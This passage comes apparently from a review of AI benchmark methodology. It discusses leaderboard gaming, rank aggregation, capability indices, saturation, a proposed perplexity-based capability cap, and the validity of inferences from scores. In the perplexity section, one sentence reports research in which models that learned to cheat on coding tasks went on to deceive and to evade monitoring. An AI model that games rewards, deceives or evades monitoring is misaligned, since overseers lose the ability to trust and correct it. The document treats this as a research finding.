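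Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, which gives several of the researchers an interest in the outcome. They disclose this and accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting the public try a model before its release. They mainly propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would not stop a developer from releasing its luckiest version, but readers could see how many attempts it took and discount the result.

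### Learning what voters ask for

Developers with models in the Arena also see visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data brought little benefit on other tasks.

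This is good evidence that training can fit a model to one source of questions, but it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI used their data in this way. The effect on Arena scores is also somewhat uncertain, because ArenaHard is a substitute for the real votes. Scores on the two correlate at 98.6% for models in general, but that may not hold for a model tuned to Arena prompts.

The improvement is real for users who ask the kinds of questions that Arena visitors ask, because they will get answers that such visitors prefer. Users who need a model for another purpose will gain little from the same training, although the model's leaderboard position will look just as good.

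### Combining tasks is a voting problem

Most leaderboards combine results from several tasks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) treats this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task ranks the models, and the rule used to combine those rankings can change which model wins.

Consider two strong models, A and B, and a weak one, C, with these scores on five tasks:

| Task | A | B | C |
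|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 84 | 60 |
| 2 | 85 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| 5 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| Average score | 78.0 | 76.6 | 60.8 |

Suppose the leaderboard orders models by their average rank. Before C enters, A comes first on three tasks and second on two, for an average rank of 1.4. B has an average of 1.6, so A leads. Once C enters, A drops from second to third on tasks 4 and 5, and its average rank becomes 1.8. B's average stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead. C's arrival has reversed the order of A and B, even though neither has changed and C is far behind both.

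Ordering the models by average score avoids this problem, because C's scores don't enter into A's or B's average, but it gives more weight to tasks on which scores are more spread out. Suppose the organisers of tasks 4 and 5 subtract a point for every wrong answer, so that 70% right and 30% wrong gives a score of 40. This doubles every gap on those two tasks. The averages become 65.0 for A and 65.2 for B, so B wins even though no model has changed its answers.

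Other rules help in some cases. *Copeland's rule* ranks models by how many rivals each beats on a majority of tasks. It puts A first with or without C, because A beats each of the others on three of the five tasks. But adding a system can still change the ranking if the majorities form a cycle. *Better than Average* (2021) gives an example, corrected here for a misprint, with three systems and three tests. The first system scores 1, 2 and 3, and the second scores 2, 3 and 1, so the second leads because it wins on two tests. Adding a third system that scores 3, 1 and 2 makes all three tie, because each now beats one rival and loses to the other.

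No rule is free of such faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy three conditions:

- If every task places X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order X and Y, and not on any other model.
- No single task decides the whole ranking.

The theorem shows that failures are possible, but not that they are common. *Better than Average* found no cases in real data where a third system changed the order of two others when a comparison used more than ten test items. Each item had a vote in that study, so a typical test had many votes. A leaderboard that combines a dozen tasks, with one vote each, has fewer votes to stabilise the result.

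Reversals are possible because tasks disagree. If all five tasks in the table ranked A above B, no third model could put B ahead under average ranks. But tasks that always agree give readers hardly more information than a single task would. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Hardt, who describe this as an inherent trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tasks differ in how they rank models, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to changes that should not matter. A benchmark designer who wants to cover many abilities must therefore either accept a less stable overall winner or publish the separate results and let readers apply their own weights.

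### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining benchmarks is harder still when developers have run different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on one scale. In a simple form of such a model, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

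$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together.

The method works with missing scores as long as the tests overlap. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, the method can compare them through test 2. It can also track progress after scores on one benchmark approach their maximum. On a benchmark with difficulty 130 and $a_b = 0.1$, a model with capability 130 would score 50% and one with 140 would score 73%. Between 160 and 170, the same ten-point gain in capability would raise the score only from 95% to 98%. A harder benchmark would separate these stronger models better, and the index places it on the same scale.

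Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The index may therefore be unable to distinguish between the capabilities of two models a few points apart, even though each score is based on many benchmarks.

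Developers gain less from cheating on any single test under the ECI, because the index combines the inflated score with all the others. It offers less protection against methods that raise many scores at once. Practice with multiple-choice questions, for example, can do this, and the index will record the result as a gain in capability. Selective reporting is also a risk wherever the index relies on scores that developers chose to publish. And a single number can't show that a model is better than its rivals at programming and worse at law, so the method has to treat that pattern as scatter around an average.

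### When top scores can't be told apart

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 had the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the test appeared in 2020, with 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answer key.

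This is *saturation*, the state in which the top models score near a benchmark's ceiling and can no longer be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 text benchmarks, many of which they took from the evaluation reports of major developers. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ with the uncertainty of that gap:

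$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}}+\dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the top five scores are identical, $R$ is 0 and the index $S$ is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to its uncertainty, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues class a benchmark as highly saturated if $S$ is at least 0.7 and very highly saturated if it is at least 0.9.

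The result depends heavily on $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of test items. Instead of the real number, $n$, the study uses its square root, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate the results. Take a benchmark with 1,000 items, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90%:

| Number of items used | Uncertainty of the gap | $R$ | Index $S$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
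| $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.56 | 0.09 | Low |

With the square root, the calculation treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32. The same two-point gap would still count as high saturation on a test with 20,000 questions. Neither calculation reaches the $R$ of 1.96 needed to establish a difference at the usual 95% level. But the full sample gives moderate evidence that the first model is better than the fifth, while the index suggests almost none.

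Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. When they used the full number of items instead of their chosen sample size, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

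The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the benchmark's ceiling, so five models that all score 31% on a very hard test would give an index of 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* and accept that they often can't distinguish it from saturation, because few benchmarks have a known ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model scores well above the rest.

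### What makes a benchmark last?

The study tested several common beliefs about why benchmarks become saturated. In an analysis that considered all the factors together, the most consistent patterns were that older benchmarks were more saturated and those with larger test sets were less saturated.

The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own. The index's formula includes test size, so a larger test will have a lower index even if the gap between its top models is the same. More items do separate models better, but this part of the relationship between test size and saturation follows from arithmetic and is not evidence of how developers behave.

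Once the analysis allowed for age, a benchmark's popularity explained little more about how saturated it was. Tests with free answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support this. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturated share of all private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%, so a large effect of privacy in either direction could go undetected. A better argument for the same conclusion is that hiding the answers does not stop models from becoming good at the task.

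Saturation can be a sign of success. Once most methods read handwritten digits almost without error, MNIST was no longer useful for ranking them because the task was largely solved. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself and becomes a problem only when models still differ in ways that the test can't show. Saturation can also come from faults in the test, as on SWE-bench Verified. These cases look the same in an index based on scores alone, so somebody has to examine the remaining errors.

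Saturation also makes the other effects of competition worse. If the top five models are within two points of each other, a version that scores well by chance or some training on the benchmark's format is enough to move a model from fifth place to first. Developers therefore gain most from these methods when the ranking is least informative about ability.

### Should perplexity limit how capable models become?

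In late 2026 the leaders of two AI companies argued over a measure that might avoid some of these problems. A language model's *loss* is its average error in predicting text, the skill it learns in *pretraining*, and *perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of a held-out text with $N$ pieces, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

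A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures on 22 November and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from the single process of learning to predict text. Perplexity has no question format for developers to practise and no ceiling in sight. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

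On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned the idea into a policy proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

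Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the disclosure and adds Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that pretraining loss takes no account of what models learn later through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

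| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The AECI is built from benchmarks, so some of these gains may reflect better preparation for tests. The figures don't separate preparation from ability, though it would take a great deal of preparation to produce the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 that way.

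Kaplan's next objection is that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or the form in which they test it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that models divide text into pieces differently, which makes scores hard to compare between companies. Loss can also mislead when nobody manipulates it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 99% nine times and 1% once, so it is right nine times and has a perplexity of 1.60. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 80% eight times and 40% twice. It is right only eight times, but its perplexity is lower, at 1.44, because it was never confidently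 wrong.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites 2025 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and to evade monitoring. Lorica mentions that companies might also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

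In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially since companies under a cap would work harder on everything it doesn't cover.

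Goodhart's original remark about control fits this case better than the popular version does. Developers on a leaderboard want a better score than their models deserve, but under a cap they would want a worse one. Nobody had a reason to distort perplexity while researchers used it for forecasting, and a cap would give many people a reason. The objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit but much weaker against publishing it, since a company that reports several measures has to keep more numbers consistent.

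Kaplan proposes to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Regulators would need a rule for combining them. If crossing any one limit is enough to halt a developer, a good result on one measure can't offset a bad one on another, as it could in an average. But this rule also causes more false alarms. With three independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

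## Which conclusions can a benchmark score support?

A benchmark score can support several kinds of conclusion, but each needs its own evidence. An accuracy of 90% on a photo test may be good evidence that a model will do about as well on more photos from the same source. The same score is much weaker evidence that the model recognises images well in general, or that a hospital should buy it. Psychologists have long had to work out what scores on intelligence tests and school exams show, and machine learning researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

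### Valid inferences

People often call a test valid or invalid. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead follow the educational researcher Michael Kane, for whom validity belongs to an inference from a score. A high mark in arithmetic may be good evidence that a child can add and poor evidence that the child would make a good engineer. They write an inference from benchmark scores as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

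where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. If the assumptions are false, the scores may be perfectly correct and still not support the conclusion.

To check an inference, researchers state the intended conclusion, list conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Kane compares the steps of an inference to the spans of a bridge, where one broken span is enough to close the crossing. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five such steps:

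| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get a similar result on more data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come from one distribution and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would get a similar result on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold across related problems and data, and results on one metric are informative about others |
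| Conceptualisation | The result describes the task itself, such as image classification | The benchmark's problem, data and metric represent the task well |
| Predictability | The best score is close to the best that any model could achieve | The models are varied, the dataset is large and the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a particular way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

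The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

### What progress on ImageNet meant

Researchers treated falling error rates on ImageNet as progress in image classification as a whole. That claim requires generalisation, extrapolation and conceptualisation. Generalisation is fairly well supported, because the test set is large and years of competition seem to have inflated scores very little.

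A benchmark score does not support claims about how accurate a model will be on new data, because accuracy fell even on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Model rankings largely carry over to new web images, but not to some images collected for practical work.

Benchmark scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. Rankings stay much the same whether a model may name one category or five, and whether or not the labels allow several correct answers. But the gaps between models shrank when experts supplied several labels per image.

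Whether a score supports conclusions about the task itself depends on how well the benchmark represents that task, which adding more test pictures can't settle. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, but Shankar and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. A photo of a desk, for example, might show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen. If two labels fit each of the ambiguous pictures equally well, and the official label was picked from the two at random, a model that recognised everything perfectly but could give only one answer would still have an error rate of about 10%.

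The competition's *top-5* metric allows five guesses per picture, which reduces this problem but creates another. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model gets full marks for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but none for guessing standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign, even though all five of the latter are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. The competition's error rate therefore does not measure the share of pictures that a model misunderstood.

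These design choices also affect rankings. The organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder, and dogs now make up 118 of the 1,000 categories. If every category has the same number of pictures, a model that scores ten points higher than a rival on dogs and the same on everything else leads by 1.2 points overall. That could decide the order of two close competitors but would hardly affect a comparison between models ten points apart.

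### Low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge

It is as easy to read too much into a low score as into a high one. In 2017 sociologists held the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how American children's lives would turn out. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth around 2000. The 160 teams used information collected up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and whether a parent or carer had lost a job.

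The metric compared each team's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the real outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than when predicting the average. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the best models were only slightly better than a simple one.

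It is tempting to conclude that nobody can predict such outcomes well. That would be a predictability inference, and Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show why it is difficult to justify. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

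The irreducible error arises because children with identical records $X$ still get different grades $Y$. The learning error arises because the model's prediction $\hat{f}(X)$ differs from the true average for children with those records. A low score doesn't show which part is larger. In the Challenge, teams had 12,942 features per child but only 2,121 training cases for grades, so the learning error could have been substantial. The irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of features, so recording more about each child could lower it, but would also make learning harder.

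Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions. Grades ran from 1 to 4. One boy had a predicted average of 3.15 but got 1.75, because that term he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. No data from age 9 could have revealed that this would happen. Better data might have improved the prediction for a girl who was predicted to get 2.71 but got 1.25. At age 9 she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option on the form, which did not convey how severe their conflicts were.

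These cases make several sources of error plausible, but they can't show how much each contributed. Explanations are also easier to find once the result is known. Other studies suggest that some outcomes are easier to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a score of 0.53 on the same metric for the hourly wages of people in their 40s. They reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but accept the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available are better than chance but poor, especially for young people from disadvantaged groups. Even *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* refers only to practical limits "in some settings".

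Here the level of the scores was more reliable than the ranking of the models, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet. When researchers repeatedly resampled the evaluation data, the best model for predicting grades changed more than half the time, but every model still did poorly. Comparing scores between outcomes is also risky. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that job loss occurred in 21% of the training cases and eviction in 6%, so their $R^2$ values are hard to compare.

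A decision inference would need still more evidence. If a school offers tutoring to every child whose predicted grade falls below a threshold, even poor predictions might be good enough, as long as tutoring is cheap and doesn't harm children who don't need it. But if the school were deciding which children to exclude, much better predictions might still be unacceptable.

### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

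In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure general ability in vision or language. They compare benchmarks presented as general measures to a museum that the Muppet Grover visits in a children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary, including one devoted to carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

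"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that any benchmark consists of data, tasks and metrics that somebody chose in a particular context. General ability is supposed to be independent of context, so success on the benchmark can't establish it. Adding more tasks wouldn't remove this limitation, because somebody would have to choose those in a particular context too.

The history of well-known benchmarks supports part of this argument. About 45% of the pictures in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. The creators of GLUE, a set of English language tests, did not start from a theory of what understanding language involves. They gathered 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them mainly by practical criteria such as licences and data formats. Nevertheless, in 2021 Microsoft described its model's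 score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, as an important milestone towards general AI.

The limited number of tasks is not a good objection on its own. A poll of 1,000 people can represent millions, because pollsters can define the population and draw a sample from it. The more serious problem is that nobody has defined the population of all language tasks, and GLUE's tasks are not a sample from one.

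Scores may still indicate something broader than the tasks in the test. For example, the agreement between benchmark rankings after equal practice suggests a common factor behind the scores, but not that this factor extends to tasks unlike those in the benchmarks. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but restrict them to concrete, well-defined tasks. They would study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a model's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

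### Do benchmarks measure the abilities they name?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how creators of language-model benchmarks address construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each.

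| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the benchmarks that defined the ability they test, 47.8% used a contested definition, as is common for terms such as "harmlessness". Many also took test items from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

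The review recommends, among other things, precisely defining the ability being tested, testing separately for unrelated demands such as a strict answer format, choosing representative items and analysing errors. Bean and colleagues apply these standards to GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

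The reviewers found a weakness in nearly every paper, but this is less damning than it sounds. A benchmark with a 70% chance of meeting each of five independent standards would meet all five only 17% of the time. A missing justification also doesn't prove that a test is bad. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The 16% figure for statistical reporting is harder to dismiss, since almost any benchmark could include error bars.

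Reading papers can't show what a test measures in practice, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings, after excluding eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable results. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, frequently produced conflicting rankings. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

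BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

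The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. Stronger models may improve at both even if the two are distinct, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 6 to 16. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also accept that disagreement among safety tests may mean that a term such as "bias" covers several problems.

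### Human exams for models

Developers also report their models' scores on exams written for people, such as university entrance tests and the bar exam. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) object to treating these scores as evidence of human traits. They compare this practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

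Their technical argument is about *measurement invariance*, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. In a simple model, the score on item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the hidden trait, $\alpha_i$ a baseline, $\lambda_i$ the strength of the link between the trait and the answer, and $\varepsilon_i$ chance variation. Invariance requires that members of any group $g$ with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores:

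$$F(X\mid\xi=y,g)=F(X\mid\xi=y)$$

Psychologists check this by estimating the baselines and links separately for each group. If these estimates differ between groups, the same total score may correspond to different levels of the trait.

A human-like score on a personality test can mislead, because a model that gives the same answer to every item can appear to have an ordinary human personality. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second item is scored in reverse, so the scores are 4 and 2, and the average is 3. Human averages on one standard test range from 2.89 to 3.66.

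For a human candidate, passing the bar exam is some evidence of related skills, such as checking that a legal case exists, because people usually learn them together. A model may be able to pass the exam without having those related skills. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that AI had generated. The incident illustrates the danger of assuming that a model has the related skills, though it doesn't show that exam results led the lawyers to trust the system.

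The strongest reply is that an exam can be useful without measuring a human trait. A model that answers 90% of new bar-exam questions correctly can answer questions of that kind, however it does so. That generalisation inference doesn't require measurement invariance between people and models. Sühr and colleagues allow for this reply, since they accept that comparisons with people can be informative and that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models trained on the same data. Their argument is convincing against claims about human-like intelligence or personality, but not against every use of an exam.

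Even tests designed for AI would be hard to calibrate. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, but it is unclear what the equivalent population would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers shouldn't simply give human tests to models, but they think psychology's methods of validating tests can transfer to AI.

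### Guidance and certification

Much of the argument about benchmarks comes from people using the same score for different purposes, which Koyejo compares to a compass and a certificate. A developer checking whether a change helped needs the score to move in the right direction, even if its level is wrong. A buyer or regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs the level to be meaningful. The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar distinction in 1967 between *formative* evaluation, which helps improve something during development, and *summative* evaluation, which judges the result.

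Interviews in *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) support the distinction. The 19 interviewees, all in the United States, worked in research, product development or policy. All used benchmarks to compare models. Academic researchers could treat a higher score as success in itself, and one interviewee said that a paper wouldn't get published unless its method beat the benchmark. People in product and policy roles also needed to know whether the better model was good enough. One described a legal benchmark on which models scored 70% to 80%, which might be too low to rely on, or impressive if human experts scored 60%.

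Models were rejected for low scores more often than they were approved for high ones. This makes sense if a test covers something a user needs but not everything. But a low score can also mislead. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks whose rankings barely matched those from an earlier study. The mismatch probably arose because models had put their answers in the wrong format.

The interviews are limited evidence of how common these practices are. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were men, some joined through referrals, and few had decided against using benchmarks. The interviewees also described their own decisions, which Hardy and colleagues did not observe. Koyejo co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for his argument.

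The accuracy required depends on the consequences of a mistake. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who suggested that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while somebody about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Koyejo adds that different mistakes usually affect different people. A developer who misreads a score may waste a round of training, but if an unsafe system passes a certification test, it may harm people who had no say in the decision.

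Regulators are in a particularly difficult position because they often have to rely on standard evidence collected beforehand, whereas a company can try a system on a small scale before committing to it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing the accuracy and security of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Both uses are closer to certification than to guidance. Developers also have a reason to optimise for any threshold written into a rule.

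Koyejo admits that benchmarks can fail as guidance too, since unequal preparation, cheating by agents and saturation can all change the order of models. Researchers still have to find out which rankings each of these problems changes. He also concedes that errors during development can reach users if nobody catches them before release. Certificates already exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build a general certificate for AI systems with open-ended uses, because its scores would have to predict how a system behaves in actual use.

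## Can a test stay unfamiliar to the models it tests?

Test designers can keep individual questions new to a model, but keeping a whole type of question new is much harder. They can hide a test, refresh it with newer material, or have people write questions that current models get wrong. Each method still allows some kinds of preparation. The creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles had a more ambitious goal, which was to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Leading models scored below 1% on the latest version in March 2026 and almost 100% by September.

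### Hidden, refreshed and adversarial tests

A model can't memorise questions that are absent from its training data, so the simplest way to keep a test unfamiliar is to keep its questions secret. This is difficult with commercial models, because evaluators have to send the questions to the company that runs the model. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind ARC-AGI, therefore keeps two hidden sets. Under its testing policy, commercial models are tested on a "semi-private" set, and their providers agree not to retain the data. Only a few trusted parties may use the other set, which determines the results of the organisation's yearly competition.

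Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't prevent saturation or stop developers from training models on the task being tested, which helps most when the hidden questions resemble public ones. It also means that outsiders can't check the test for faulty items the way OpenAI's engineers checked SWE-bench Verified.

Refreshed tests rely on dates instead. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles. Using newer questions guards against contamination if developers correctly report when their training data ends. But new contest problems will be much like old ones, so a model trained on years of past contests is still well prepared. Scores from different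 months are also hard to compare, because a drop may only mean that the new problems are harder. A refresh may also add too few questions for a precise score. With 50 new problems and 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

For an *adversarial* test, people write questions until the current model gets one wrong. Dynabench, a platform that researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, organised this kind of testing for tasks such as natural language inference. The method addresses saturation because the questions get harder as models improve. It can also expose shortcuts. If a model treats the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, a writer who notices can make it fail with a hypothesis that contains the word but follows from the premise.

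When writers choose test questions to defeat a particular model, the scores depend on which model they chose. Suppose two models each answer about 90% of ordinary questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the writers keep only questions that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% on the test and the second scores about 90%, although the two are equally good.

### Why adversarial collection can stall

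Developers can also train on the questions that earlier models got wrong, hoping that each round will produce a better model. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies a basic mathematical version of this process, in which data collection alternates with fitting a new model. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds.

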